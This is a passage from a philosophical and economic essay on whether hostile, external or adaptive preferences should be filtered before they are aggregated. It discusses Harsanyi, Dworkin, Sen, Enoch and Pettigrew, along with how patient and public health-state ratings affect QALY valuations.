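This allows the ascetic's preference to count, but it may also allow that of the white student who wants white classmates, since he too is choosing the company he keeps. Chang says only that officials need not exclude all personal preferences that rest on moral views, so Chang could still exclude the student's, but he would need a reason other than the distinction between personal and external preferences. That distinction is also not entirely sharp. As Chang notes, Dworkin never said what counts as a "good", and if seeing one's enemies suffer is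 a good, then a wish to see it is personal.

### Counting the same welfare twice

The economist Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, gives a version of the double-counting argument that doesn't depend on whether the external preference is admirable. He imagines a society of two people. The first cares only about his own welfare. The second cares about her own welfare and half as much about his, so her utility, which measures what she prefers, is her own welfare plus half of his.

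| Option | His welfare | Her welfare | Her utility | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

Under x she has a welfare of 7 and he has 2, while under y she has 2 and he has 6. The worse-off person has 2 in both cases and y has less welfare in total, yet adding up utilities favours y. This is because the sum counts his welfare one and a half times, once through his utility and again, at half strength, through hers, but counts her welfare only once. Ng concludes that society should add up welfare and choose x. Her generosity is a concern for his welfare, which that total already includes.

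The argument would fail if people cared about others only through their own feelings, because their utility would then be just their happiness. Ng gives a thought experiment to show that this isn't so. A devil makes you press one of two buttons. The first gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The second gives you 999 trillion and everyone else 100 trillion. You will forget the choice immediately, so you can't feel guilty. Ng thinks most people would press the second button, giving up some of their own happiness for the sake of others.

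He calls this *concern* and separates it from *minding*, which means feeling better or worse because of how other people are doing. He thinks the total should include minding but not concern. He objects to Dworkin's filter because it would ignore a mother's grief at the death of her child, which could make her suffer more than hunger would.

Dworkin would reject some consequences of Ng's own rule. Ng imagines drawing lots to decide which of two similar people must die, one with no close friends and one with many relatives who love her. He hopes that the loved one survives, since her death would cause more grief. For Dworkin, that makes a person's chances depend on other people's affection for her. And if feelings count whatever their object, a torturer's enjoyment counts too. Ng allows that officials may have to disregard many such feelings because of practical difficulties and bad side effects,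 but Harsanyi's filter excludes them in principle.

### When everyone agrees

A content test can also reject something that everyone wants. The best-known example is in Amartya Sen's 1970 article "The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal." Under the weak Pareto principle, if every person prefers one option to another, that option is better for society.

Sen's society has two members, a prude and a lewd man, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. The prude would rather not read it, and the lewd man would like to. But the prude would be more upset by the lewd man enjoying the book than by reading it himself, and the lewd man would enjoy the prude's embarrassment more than the book. Suppose each person's wish about his own reading has a strength of 1 and his wish about the other's reading a strength of 3.

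| Who reads the book | Prude, all wishes | Lewd man, all wishes | Total, all wishes | Total, wishes about own reading only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | −1 | +3 | +2 | −1 |
| The lewd man | −3 | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both men prefer the prude reading the book to the lewd man reading it. But if officials ignore what each man wants the other to do, the best outcome is for the lewd man to read it, and both men like that less.

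Sen stated the problem in terms of rights. Suppose each man has a right to decide what he reads. Given the lewd man's right, it is better that he read the book than that nobody does. It is also better that nobody read it than that the prude does, because the prude has the same right. Both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so the Pareto principle implies that the prude's reading it is better than the lewd man's reading it. Each outcome is therefore worse than one of the others, and none is best. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle must sometimes be overridden. Kaplow and Shavell drew the opposite conclusion from a more general version of the conflict. They argued that anyone who accepts the Pareto principle has to give up every principle of fairness and count all preferences, including hostile ones.

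Chang looks for a way between them. He starts from the philosopher Allan Gibbard's proposal that people should be able to trade their rights. The prude could agree to read the book if the lewd man agreed not to. Sen objected that the lewd man couldn't make sure the prude really read it, and that one of them might refuse the deal because he believes in minding his own business. Chang thinks the first objection only shows that the deal is hard to enforce. In the second case, a man who refuses doesn't prefer the deal, all his values considered, so the two men no longer both prefer it and there is no conflict.

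Chang then applies the same idea to filters in general. Officials use the filter only when people disagree. They find the option that does best on the filtered count and treat it as something each person is entitled to. If everybody prefers another option, they move to that one. In Sen's example, the lewd man reading the book does best on the filtered count, but both men would rather the prude read it, so society should prefer that too.

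He defends this order by appealing to the reasons for the filter. Harsanyi and Dworkin both wanted to stop some people from losing out to satisfy other people's hostile or partial wishes. When everyone prefers the change, nobody loses, so the filter has no one to protect, and overruling the two men would amount to telling them what they ought to want.

Kaplow and Shavell found it odd that a penny could determine whether officials filter preferences. If everyone gains from a reform, even if one person gains only a penny, officials count all preferences. If that person loses a penny instead, they ignore some of them. Chang accepts this result because in the second case officials are asking someone to make a sacrifice, however small, and must show that the reason is legitimate.

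Sen's example also shows a drawback of the solution. Suppose that the lewd man is away and the only choice is whether the prude reads the book or nobody does. The two disagree, so the filter applies, and the better outcome is that nobody reads it. When the lewd man comes back and could read it himself, the best outcome is that the prude reads it. Adding a third option has reversed the order of the other two. Chang admits that his rankings break conditions that social choice theorists sometimes impose, but he thinks these conditions are too strict because they rule out any theory with rights that people can trade.

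### What a content test does in the valley

The twenty-one new minds want the valley built on. If they want it so that they can live there, their wish is neither hostile nor about what other people get. It passes the tests of Harsanyi, Dworkin and Chang, and Ng's argument doesn't apply to it. Their votes therefore still count, and building wins by sixty-one votes to sixty.

A content test would exclude the minds' twenty-one votes if their designer had made them want to build in order to spite the hikers, and the valley would stay wild by sixty to forty. It would also exclude the vote of anyone among the original forty whose only motive was spite, since the test applies whether the hostility came from a designer, a parent or the person's own quarrels. A designer could easily get around the test by giving the minds a harmless motive.

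The tests give different results for minds that don't care about the valley themselves and only want the forty builders to get their way. Harsanyi's original list of hostile motives wouldn't include this wish. Dworkin would exclude it as an external preference. Ng would exclude it to the extent that it is concern for the builders' welfare and not a feeling of the minds' own.

Dworkin's wider filter can also hurt the side that wants protection. Suppose twenty-five of the sixty never go to the valley and want it left wild only so that other people can walk there. Their preference is external, so the filter excludes it, and the builders win by forty to thirty-five before anybody has created any minds. Dworkin could still defend the valley with an argument about what the town owes to future generations, but that argument would have to succeed without the twenty-five votes.

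Putting unanimity first, as Chang does, makes no difference to the valley, because the town disagrees about it. But in Sen's example it gives a designer an easy way to change the result. Chang argues that if the two men's wishes about each other count towards unanimity, a bystander's wish about them must count too. So a designer who wanted the lewd man to have the book could create one mind that shared this preference. Agreement would no longer be unanimous, so the filter would apply again and the lewd man would get the book. Under strict unanimity, one dissenting mind is enough however many people agree, though Chang says the requirement can be relaxed, which would make this harder.

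## Tests for preferences formed under deprivation

In some poor households, women go hungry although there is enough food for everyone, because they leave it for husbands and sons who already have plenty. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) discusses an example based on the philosopher Serene Khader's reports of this practice. A young woman grows up in a highly conservative society where women commonly starve themselves in this way. She does the same, and she sincerely prefers her husband having more than enough to having enough herself.

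Content tests handle the case of the woman who eats last badly. Harsanyi's filter would count her wish at full weight, since it contains no ill will. Dworkin's would exclude the part that concerns what her husband gets, but it would do the same to a woman who gave up food out of love in a place where nobody expected her to. The two women differ in how their wishes arose, so only an origin test can separate them. Philosophers call the first woman's wish an adaptive preference, meaning one shaped by the narrowness of its holder's options, often through deprivation. They disagree about what is wrong with such preferences, and *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) takes the large number of competing explanations as a sign that there is no consensus. Her case is a good one for comparing these explanations.

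### Elster's fox

Jon Elster coined the term "adaptive preferences" in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Preferences like the fox's are a problem for anyone who adds up preferences. Suppose a landowner closes a footpath, and ten years later the council asks whether anyone minds. If the villagers have persuaded themselves that the walk was never worth taking, the total will show no loss from the closure.

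Adaptation in Elster's sense is unconscious, since the fox never decides to stop wanting the grapes. Someone who sets out to want less, as a Stoic might, is doing what Elster calls character planning. He thinks this is more compatible with autonomy, roughly the control people have over their own lives. He also thinks adaptation usually makes people think worse of what they can't have, while character planning usually makes them think better of what they have. Enoch finds the contrast too simple but partly right.

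Elster also stated a formal condition that autonomous preferences should meet. Let S₁ and S₂ be two sets of feasible options, and let P₁ and P₂ stand for a person's strict preferences when she faces each set. Then there should be no options *x* and *y* for which

*x* P₁ *y* and *y* P₂ *x*.

Under this condition, a change in what is possible for a person should not reverse her ranking of any two options, including options she can't have. The condition allows a preference to become indifference, or indifference to become a preference.

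Suppose a woman could become a teacher, a seamstress or a farm labourer, and ranks them in that order. The teacher-training college then stops admitting women.

| Her ranking after the closure | Elster's condition |
|---|---|
| Teacher, seamstress, labourer | Met |
| Teacher and seamstress equal, then labourer | Met |
| Seamstress, teacher, labourer | Broken: teacher and seamstress have swapped places |
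| Teacher, labourer, seamstress | Broken: seamstress and labourer have swapped places, though both are still open to her |

In the first row she will probably become a seamstress, but that doesn't make her preference adaptive. Enoch makes the same point about a teenager who ranks composing first, philosophy second and law third, then learns that she lacks the talent to compose. If she chooses philosophy over law, she is acting on a ranking she always had. Her preference becomes adaptive only if she convinces herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could have been a great composer. Enoch also sets aside cases where an option has only become harder to get. A fox who gives up because the climb is tiring still prefers having the grapes, other things equal.

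Some reversals come from learning. The woman in the example might take an apprenticeship, discover that she loves sewing, and end up with the ranking in the third row. Elster's test for telling learning from adaptation is to consider what would happen if the college reopened. A preference that came from experience should survive, while an adaptive one should tend to switch back.

The condition compares two rankings by the same person, but the woman who eats last may have only ever had one. If men have eaten first in every household she has known, she never had an earlier set of options under which she ranked things differently. Someone could instead compare her ranking with the one she would have had if she had grown up elsewhere, but almost everybody would fail that version of the test. For example, a man raised by the sea who prefers swimming to skiing might have preferred skiing if he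 had grown up in the mountains. Enoch notes that it isn't clear whether Elster's original idea applies to oppression at all.

### Sen's widows

Amartya Sen argued that people who have long been poor learn to enjoy small mercies and to want only what seems within reach, because constant longing would make their lives unbearable. If officials measure well-being by pleasure or by the strength of desires, they will record a small loss for the people who lack the most. They may record a bigger loss for a prosperous man who misses a holiday than for a labourer who misses meals.

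Amartya Sen's best-known evidence, presented in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), comes from a 1944 survey by the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health in Singur, near Calcutta. The survey took place the year after the Bengal famine, and people reported on their own health. In it, 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows. For "indifferent" health alone, the figures were 45.6 percent of widowers and none of the widows.

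Subtracting the second pair of figures from the first leaves 2.9 percent of widowers and 2.5 percent of widows who called themselves ill, so nearly all of the gap comes from the vaguer answer, "indifferent". A person who calls her health indifferent is comparing it with the health she thinks she can expect, and Sen thought that widows, who were among the most deprived people in Bengal, had learned to expect very little.

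The survey answers alone can't establish that the widows had adapted to deprivation. Sen relied on other evidence that women in the region fared worse than men, and without it one could read the figures as showing that the widows were healthier. A widow might also have felt ill but thought it improper to complain to an interviewer.

Even if Sen is right about the widows, the survey measured how people judged their condition, and a person can be content with her condition and still want a different one. Enoch cites the philosopher Peter Railton on patients with a permanent colostomy, a surgical opening through which the bowel empties into a bag. They report being happier than they had expected, and happier than patients whose colostomy is temporary, but they would still prefer to live without one. If the widows were like these patients, their wish for a doctor would be as strong as anyone's,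 and a filter on preferences would have nothing to correct. Sen's evidence is strongest against measuring well-being by contentment. He concluded that officials should look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be.

### Nussbaum's cases and Khader's definition

Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described Indian women who had put up with conditions most observers would call unjust. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her, because she thought the beatings were bad but that women had to bear such things. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln and didn't protest that men there earned more for easier work and could expect promotion. Women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh were malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, but they didn't think of their conditions as unhealthy before a government programme encouraged them to discuss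 their situation.

The fox gives up something he once wanted, but the women in Andhra Pradesh seem never to have wanted what they lack. Nussbaum calls this lifelong habituation and thinks Elster's account misses it. She also objects that adjusting to what is possible can be healthy, as when children stop wanting to fly like birds. She instead judges preferences against a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health, bodily integrity and the ability to take part in politics. A preference that goes against the list is a weak reason for denying someone what is on it. Her test therefore depends partly on what a person prefers. The woman who eats last would fail it because she is undernourished, and so would the woman who goes hungry for love.

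Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) adds conditions about origin. She separates *inappropriately* adaptive preferences from the many harmless ones that people adjust to their circumstances. A preference is inappropriately adaptive if it meets three conditions:

- It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, meaning a minimally good human life.
- The person formed it under conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing.
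- She could be expected to change it if she examined it and lived under better conditions.

Applying this definition to the woman who eats last requires knowing how she would act in better conditions. If she stopped going short once food was secure and other women in the village ate with the men, her preference would have been inappropriately adaptive. If she still preferred to eat last, Khader's third condition would not be met. Khader also warns against assuming that such women have no sense of their own worth. A woman may go hungry because it earns her respect in the household or protection from violence, and so trade one part of a good life for another.

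Some writers have since changed the definition. *First among equals?* (2024), a paper in medical ethics, uses Khader's phrase for preferences that are based on social injustice and may perpetuate it. This definition includes a preference's effects as well as its origin, and it would cover the woman's preference for eating last if her daughters learned to copy her.

### Bad reasons and hidden causes

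Other philosophers look for the fault in how the person came to the preference, without asking whether her life is going well. Enoch first considers whether adaptive preferences are irrational. If someone offers you a large sum to believe that the number of stars is even, the money makes the belief useful to have but is no evidence that it's true. Likewise, the fox's disappointment at not reaching the grapes gives him a reason to stop wanting them, but it doesn't make them any less sweet. On this test, a preference is at fault if the person adopted it because it was useful to have, and not because of anything about the option itself. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* also finds an error of reasoning in some of these preferences, arguing that people change the meaning of the reasons behind the new preference.

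The woman who eats last fails Enoch's version of the test if she stopped wanting more food because wanting it hurt. So does the teenager who talks herself out of music, although nobody has deprived her of anything. Enoch adds that adapting may still be wise overall, since it can help someone living under oppression survive. He doesn't think this kind of irrationality makes a preference any less the person's own, so he looks for another account of what is special about oppression.

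Ben Colburn, in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks Elster does not adequately explain why. Colburn argues that adaptation involves covert influence, meaning that the person is *necessarily* unaware of what explains her preference. Covert influence undermines autonomy because, to that extent, she has not decided on the preference for herself.

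The word "necessarily" matters because some preferences would survive the discovery of their hidden causes. A man may love a song because he first heard it on a happy holiday he has forgotten. If a friend reminded him of the holiday, he could accept the explanation and still love the song. But the fox could hardly go on thinking that the grapes were sour while telling himself that he thought so only because they were out of reach. This also gives Colburn an answer to Enoch's remark that unconscious causes shape all our preferences to some extent, since we would keep our preferences after learning of most of those causes.

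If the woman who eats last came to want less without noticing, because more was impossible, her preference fails Colburn's test. But her mother may have told her that women eat last because men matter more, and she may believe it and be happy to give it as her reason. Her preference then passes because nothing about that explanation is hidden from her, although many people would find this case more disturbing.

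### Enoch's test: injustice in the history

Enoch's own test is meant for people who fully endorse the preference. Harry Frankfurt's account of autonomy, which Enoch considers, gives priority to people's preferences about their own preferences, as Goodin did with the smoker. On this account, a desire is less fully mine if I would rather not have it or not act on it. But the woman who eats last may want to go short, want to be the sort of woman who does, and approve of that too. Enoch thinks her full endorsement shows how deep the oppression goes.

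He also rejects a test based on content alone, since the woman who starves herself for love may have the same wish without any failure of autonomy. A content test would also have to approve of a preference improved by unjust means. So he looks instead at what caused the preference. Every preference has causes outside the person, so he needs a way to identify the bad causes. A list such as "coercion and manipulation" is too short, because the deeply oppressed may have suffered neither. He also doubts that anyone could define either term without making moral judgments.

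He proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if it was "shaped (in the appropriate way) under the causal influence of unjust conditions". The conditions must violate that person's own rights or entitlements. The woman who eats last grew up in a social order that routinely violated hers, so her preference fails this test. The fox's passes because nobody wronged him. It would fail if he had been entitled to grapes within easy reach and someone had moved them away.

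The phrase "in the appropriate way" excludes accidental connections. Suppose a kidnapper locks a man for years in a room with a piano, and the man comes to love playing. He would never have learned to play without the kidnapping, but its injustice has nothing to do with what he loves. Enoch admits that he has no general account of which connections count.

Enoch adds that autonomy comes in degrees. The more serious the injustice, and the larger its part in producing the preference, the less autonomous the preference is. This could support giving such preferences less weight instead of removing them. The woman can also make the preference her own later, perhaps by coming to understand how she acquired it and then endorsing it. Critics may worry that, on a demanding theory of justice, most people's preferences would be less than fully autonomous. Enoch accepts that this could be true and thinks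 it would be a fault in politics, not in his theory.

Enoch's criterion does not by itself justify filtering preferences before aggregating them. He explains why the woman's choices lack the value of autonomy, but treats that as separate from whether satisfying her preference is good for her. On a simple view, a preference is like an itch, which is a reason to scratch however it began. If preferences are more like judgments about what is worth having, their history may matter more. But then, Enoch says, it's less clear why a theory of well-being should be based on preferences instead of on the things worth having. His argument therefore gives little support to a planner who wants to discount her preference because satisfying it does her less good. It would support discounting by a council that counts votes as a way of respecting people's decisions about their own lives.

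### Pettigrew's counterexamples and his alternative

In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (2024), Pettigrew leaves this further step open. He lists the treatment of adaptive preferences in social choice as a separate puzzle that Enoch's criterion might or might not help solve. His objections are to the criterion itself.

One case concerns a gay man in a severely homophobic society who prides himself on solving his problems alone. He can't overcome street attacks, police intimidation and job insecurity by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over the years the shared work becomes a source of meaning in his life, and he would now choose to defeat homophobia with the group even if he could do it alone. Oppression produced this new preference, which also violates Elster's condition because the man reversed a ranking in response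 to what was possible. But Pettigrew hesitates to say that the man's choices lack autonomy.

Enoch allows that people can make a preference their own, so he could reply that the activist has done this, since he knows exactly why he joined and approves of it. But the test would then depend largely on reflective endorsement rather than injustice, and Enoch would need to explain why the activist's endorsement counts and that of the woman who eats last doesn't. He could say that the activist understands the injustice he suffered while she doesn't see hers, but that answer wouldn't apply to a woman who understands the injustice perfectly and still prefers to eat last.

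In Pettigrew's other case, a society believes that men are naturally wise and lets boys grow up without criticism or punishment. Girls get plenty of freedom, but adults correct them when they are selfish, cruel or violent. The men end up with bad values and the women with good ones. Although the society treats women unjustly, Pettigrew is reluctant to call their preferences less autonomous. This case seems closer to the kidnapped pianist, since the same upbringing would have had the same good effect if every child had received it. Enoch might then say that the injustice is incidental.

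Pettigrew also argues that the criterion may be circular. He imagines a society in which the roles open to women involve caring for others and the roles open to men reward ambition. Women grow up moderately altruistic and men moderately self-centred, and everyone gets what they want. Whether this society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether the women's preferences are adaptive in the bad way, which on Enoch's account depends on whether the society is oppressive. Enoch can avoid the circularity if something else settles whether there is an injustice, such as a law that keeps women out of the ambitious careers. Where roles differ only by custom and expectation, as in Pettigrew's example, it is harder to find an injustice that doesn't depend on how the women formed their preferences.

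Pettigrew proposed an alternative two years later. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), which *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* accepted in May, sorts the mechanisms that form preferences by whether they can support effective consent, meaning consent that makes an otherwise wrong action permissible. In a post of the same title on the Blog of the APA (2026), he explains the idea through examples of unjust social pressure.

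In one example, you offer a guest an ornament from your shelf because you always want others to have what they want. You came to want this because your family punished you whenever you sought something for yourself. Actually wanting what your family demands is safer than pretending to want it, since you will never slip up. In another, you agree to dangerous surgery because everything you have read, watched and heard has taught you that only a productive life has value. Pettigrew thinks your consent isn't fully effective in either case.

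Holt, by contrast, never wanted children and has one only under pressure from a partner and a hostile society. Looking after the child leads Holt to see imaginative play, which once seemed dull, as a way of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew considers the consent fully effective, because the new preference came from attending to parenthood itself.

He judges a mechanism by how much room it leaves for a person's free agency and what resources it leaves her for using it. Involuntary hypnosis leaves no room, and threats leave little. A society that hides other ways of thinking leaves room but not the resources to use it. Forced contact with something leaves a person to make up her own mind about it.

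For the woman who eats last, the strength of consent then depends on how she formed her preference. It supports only weak consent if she came to prefer going hungry because relatives punished greedy girls, or because nobody around her ever suggested that women's health matters as much as men's. If relatives made her cook and serve, and she came to love feeding people over years of doing it, her preference for that work could support full consent. Pettigrew's examples suggest no similar way to form a preference for being malnourished, since paying attention to hunger is unlikely to make anyone value it.

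The alternative works well for the activist, because he came to value collective work by doing it. It is harder to apply than Enoch's test, since two people in the same unjust society can reach the same preference by different mechanisms. Holt's case might also be explained by rationalising after the fact, since a parent can't undo having a child and has good reason to see the decision in a good light. Pettigrew lists this as a separate mechanism, but an observer might be unable to tell it from attention in Holt's case.

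### Three sceptical replies

The philosopher H. E. Baber, in "Adaptive Preference" (2007), doubts that most deprived people have the preferences that theorists attribute to them. On her view, women like Jayamma and Vasanti are making the best of bad options and would take something better if anyone offered it. A person's preferences depend on what she would choose from a wider range of options as well as on what she settles for. The woman who eats last may accept hunger because she would be beaten for eating her share. She then prefers hunger to a beating, as most people would.

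If officials ask village women to choose between the present custom and equal meals, a woman who expects equal meals to turn her husband's family against her may choose the custom. Discounting her answer as adaptive would ignore a sensible judgment about her situation. Officials would do better to ask whether she would want equal meals if there were no retaliation. Enoch agrees that when someone chooses the best of a poor set of options, removing that option without changing the circumstances adds insult to injury. Baber's reply is weaker against people who would refuse the better option even without a penalty, as the woman in Enoch's example would.

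Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* counts a preference as adaptive if it is regulated by the person's set of feasible options, and argues that many of the adaptive preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. The teenager who comes to love philosophy is an obvious candidate. Everyone's options are limited, so a filter that removed all adaptive preferences would leave little to aggregate. But Bruckner thinks some adaptive preferences are irrational and unworthy, so his defence leaves room for a narrower filter. If that filter tested what a person would endorse on reflection, the woman who eats last could pass, and Enoch's objection to Frankfurt would apply again.

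Dale Dorsey, in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), goes further and argues that it is a mistake to focus on adaptation. Theorists have treated adaptive preferences as a reason to adjust their accounts of morality, justice and personal good. Dorsey thinks that when such a preference is troubling, something other than adaptation explains why. The cases already described give him some support. Few people are troubled by the teenager's preference, although it is adaptive. A woman who starves herself because a charlatan told her that hunger cures infertility hasn't adapted to anything, but her preference is at least as troubling as that of the woman who eats last.

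Most of the tests in effect support Dorsey's point, because each requires something besides adaptation: a hidden cause, a violated right, a failure to flourish, or too little room for agency. Someone who uses one of them as a filter should apply it to every preference with the same fault, even if that preference isn't adaptive. For example, the covert influence Colburn describes might also shape the preferences of rich people who have never lacked options.

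### What happens when a village votes

An origin test can work against the people it is supposed to help. Suppose a village of fifty men and fifty women votes on whether a grain ration should go to the head of each household or be split equally among the adults. All the men vote for the household head, and so do thirty women who have learned to want it that way. The other twenty women vote for equal shares, so the household head wins by eighty to twenty.

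If the council deletes the thirty women's votes, the result is fifty to twenty. If it counts them at half weight, the result is sixty-five to twenty. The men win every time, and deletion reduces women's share of the counted votes from half to about 29 percent.

Enoch's criterion does not affect the men's votes. The same social order shaped them, but it wronged the women, and he says that the injustice must typically be against the person whose preference is in question. A man might fail Colburn's test if he can't see why he likes the arrangement, and might fail a content test if he enjoys his wife's dependence. A man who simply wants more grain would pass both.

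To get a different result, the council would have to replace the thirty votes with the ones those women would have cast under fairer conditions. That would tie the vote at fifty each, but some of the women may resent the council for deciding what they would have wanted.

### What each test needs

The tests can't all be applied to the same people, because each depends on a different fact about the person's past or circumstances.

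| Test | What it needs | Who falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Elster's condition | An earlier self who ranked the options differently under a different feasible set | Someone whose options were narrow from birth |
| Khader's definition | Missing options, a standard of basic flourishing, and a prediction that the person would change under better conditions | Someone who would keep the preference in any conditions |
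| Colburn's covert influence | A cause that the person could not be aware of | Someone who openly repeats what she was taught |
| Enoch's criterion | An injustice against the person that shaped the preference | Someone deprived by drought or bad luck |
| Pettigrew's alternative | Unjust social pressure and a mechanism that left little room for agency | Someone who came to value a thing by attending to it |

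A person who has always been poor because of drought may therefore fail only Khader's test, even if her preferences match those of the woman who eats last. A mind created with its wants already in place would have no earlier self, and whether it had missed any options or suffered an injustice would depend on what its maker owed it.

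## What replaces a discounted preference in health and policy economics

In the village vote on the grain ration, deleting the thirty women's votes helped the men because the council did not replace those votes. A council that wants a better result needs to replace each vote it sets aside.

One possible substitute is what the woman herself would want under better conditions. Harsanyi distinguished people's *manifest* preferences, which show in their behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion, from their *true* preferences, which they would have if they were calm, well informed and reasoning carefully. He wanted social policy to satisfy the true ones. Suppose a man refuses an operation because he thinks it kills half the people who have it, when it kills one in a thousand. His manifest preference is to avoid the operation, but his true preference may be to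 have it. His manifest preference is easy to correct because it rests on a factual mistake.

Officials could instead use a list of capabilities such as Nussbaum's, and would then not have to guess what the woman would want. But a list of basic capabilities doesn't cover most of the things people vote on, such as where to build a swimming pool. It also doesn't include weights for the capabilities, so officials would still need some way to compare a year of hunger with a year of illness.

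The remaining option is to use other people's preferences. Health economists already do this when they value a patient's condition by asking people who don't have it.

### How people rate an illness

Many health agencies measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health. The usual scale rates health states from 0 for being dead to 1 for full health (Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya 2013, *Sick but satisfied*). Ten years in a state rated 0.6 therefore make six QALYs.

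Many researchers describe health using the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each of these five dimensions has three possible answers, so the questionnaire distinguishes 3⁵ = 243 health states.

The ratings often come from time trade-off, which asks people how many years of life they would give up to avoid a bad state. An interviewer might ask a woman to imagine living ten years with severe pain and then offer her shorter lives in full health. If she finds seven healthy years as good as ten painful ones, her rating for severe pain is 7/10 = 0.7. Hansen, Stavem and Rand (2021) note in *Time trade-off with someone to live for* that some people take other parts of their lives into account. A father may refuse to give up any years because he is thinking of his children, and Ronald Dworkin would call that part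 of his answer external.

The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. The woman chooses between staying in the painful state and taking a treatment that either cures her or kills her. If she is indifferent when the chance of a cure is 85 percent, her rating is 0.85. A visual analogue scale is simpler, since she only marks a point on a line. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, report that people tend to choose round numbers on this scale. Some economists also distrust the answers because the person gives nothing up.

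### How patients and the public differ

Patients and members of the public can both rate either their own health or an imagined condition, as when someone with arthritis imagines being blind. The gap between patients' and the public's ratings seems to come mainly from people rating their own condition. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, a paper on dementia, cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies in which the two groups gave almost identical ratings to imagined states. Patients gave higher ratings when they rated their own state and the public only imagined it.

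The gap between patients' and healthy people's ratings also depends on how it is measured. *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?* compared how two groups of patients and healthy people judged the same imagined health states. The groups ranked the states similarly, but their ratings differed moderately on a visual analogue scale and greatly in time trade-off. The researchers suspect that much of the gap found in earlier studies comes from the measurement method.

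Two larger comparisons described by Brazier and colleagues show that the groups also disagree about which problems matter most. Mann and colleagues took ratings from 3,376 patients with eight conditions, who rated their own health, and from 2,997 members of the British public, who rated described states. Anxiety and depression lowered the patients' ratings more than the public's, while pain and poor mobility lowered them less. In the United States, Rand-Hendriksen and colleagues compared 74,277 people rating their own health with 3,773 people rating described states. Self-care and pain had the largest effect on ratings of described states, while being able to carry on with usual activities had the largest effect on people's ratings of their own health. A health service that switched from the public's ratings to patients' might therefore spend more on depression and less on pain and poor mobility.

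Part of the explanation is that healthy people often picture the moment of going blind rather than the years of being blind. They also tend to overlook the parts of life that an illness does not affect. Someone who has had a lung disease for twenty years, in turn, may find full health as hard to imagine as a healthy person finds the disease. Patients may also compare themselves with other patients.

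People worst affected by a condition may be the least likely to answer a survey, which would make patients' ratings look too high. A Swedish study collected time trade-off ratings from more than 45,000 people, but only 0.1 percent, a few dozen, reported the worst level of mobility.

### One cure and ten extra years

The choice between public and patient ratings affects how treatments are valued. Suppose the public rates a condition at 0.4 and people who live with it rate it at 0.7. One treatment cures a patient who would otherwise live with the condition for ten years. Another gives a dying patient ten more years of life with the condition.

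| Treatment | Value with the public's rating | Value with patients' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cure for ten years | 10 × (1 − 0.4) = 6 QALYs | 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3 QALYs |
| Ten extra years with the condition | 10 × 0.4 = 4 QALYs | 10 × 0.7 = 7 QALYs |

If each treatment costs £60,000, the cure costs £10,000 per QALY with the public's rating and £20,000 with the patients'. The extra years cost £15,000 per QALY with the public's rating and about £8,600 with the patients'. An agency that could pay for only one treatment would choose the cure if it used the public's rating and the extra years if it used the patients'.

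In general, if the rating is *q* and the treatment lasts *n* years, the cure is worth *n*(1 − *q*) and the extra years are worth *nq*. The two values add up to *n*, so a higher rating increases the value of survival by as much as it reduces the value of a cure. Neither group's ratings are better for patients in general. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 82 articles on the subject and found writers on both sides claiming that their choice of group protected the sick.

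### The dispute over adaptation

Whether patients' higher ratings should count depends partly on how patients came to give them. In *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, Menzel, Dolan and colleagues (2002) asked whether adaptation makes patients' ratings a morally questionable basis for allocating resources, and separated several kinds of adaptation. A cyclist who loses the use of his legs may take up wheelchair racing, or get much better at using the abilities he still has. Another patient may deny how limited she has become, forget what full health was like, or expect less of life. Menzel and colleagues think it hardly desirable to base social policy on factually mistaken judgments, such as those made in denial.

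You can't tell from a patient's rating which of these happened. Two people may both give 0.7, one because he races and the other because she no longer remembers climbing stairs. Some cases are also hard to classify. Helgesson and colleagues found that writers had used "heightened stoicism", being happy with whatever seems achievable, as an argument both for and against patients' ratings.

Fairness is another argument for using the public's ratings when deciding whether to fund a cure. Adapting to a disability can take years of effort. If officials used the high ratings that adapted patients give, the cure would look less valuable, and patients who had worked hard to adapt would lose out to patients who hadn't. For life-extending treatment, the same argument favors using patients' ratings, because the public's low ratings would make a well-adapted patient's extra years look less valuable.

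Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations Of Utility And Their Implications For The Valuation Of Health*, question whether preferences should be used to value health at all. They distinguish *decision utility*, how much people want an outcome, from *experienced utility*, how the outcome feels, and argue that economists should measure experience more directly. Researchers can do this by contacting people at random moments to ask how they feel, or by asking them to go through the previous day episode by episode. A patient's time trade-off rating doesn't measure experience in this sense, because it requires her to imagine a shorter life in full health.

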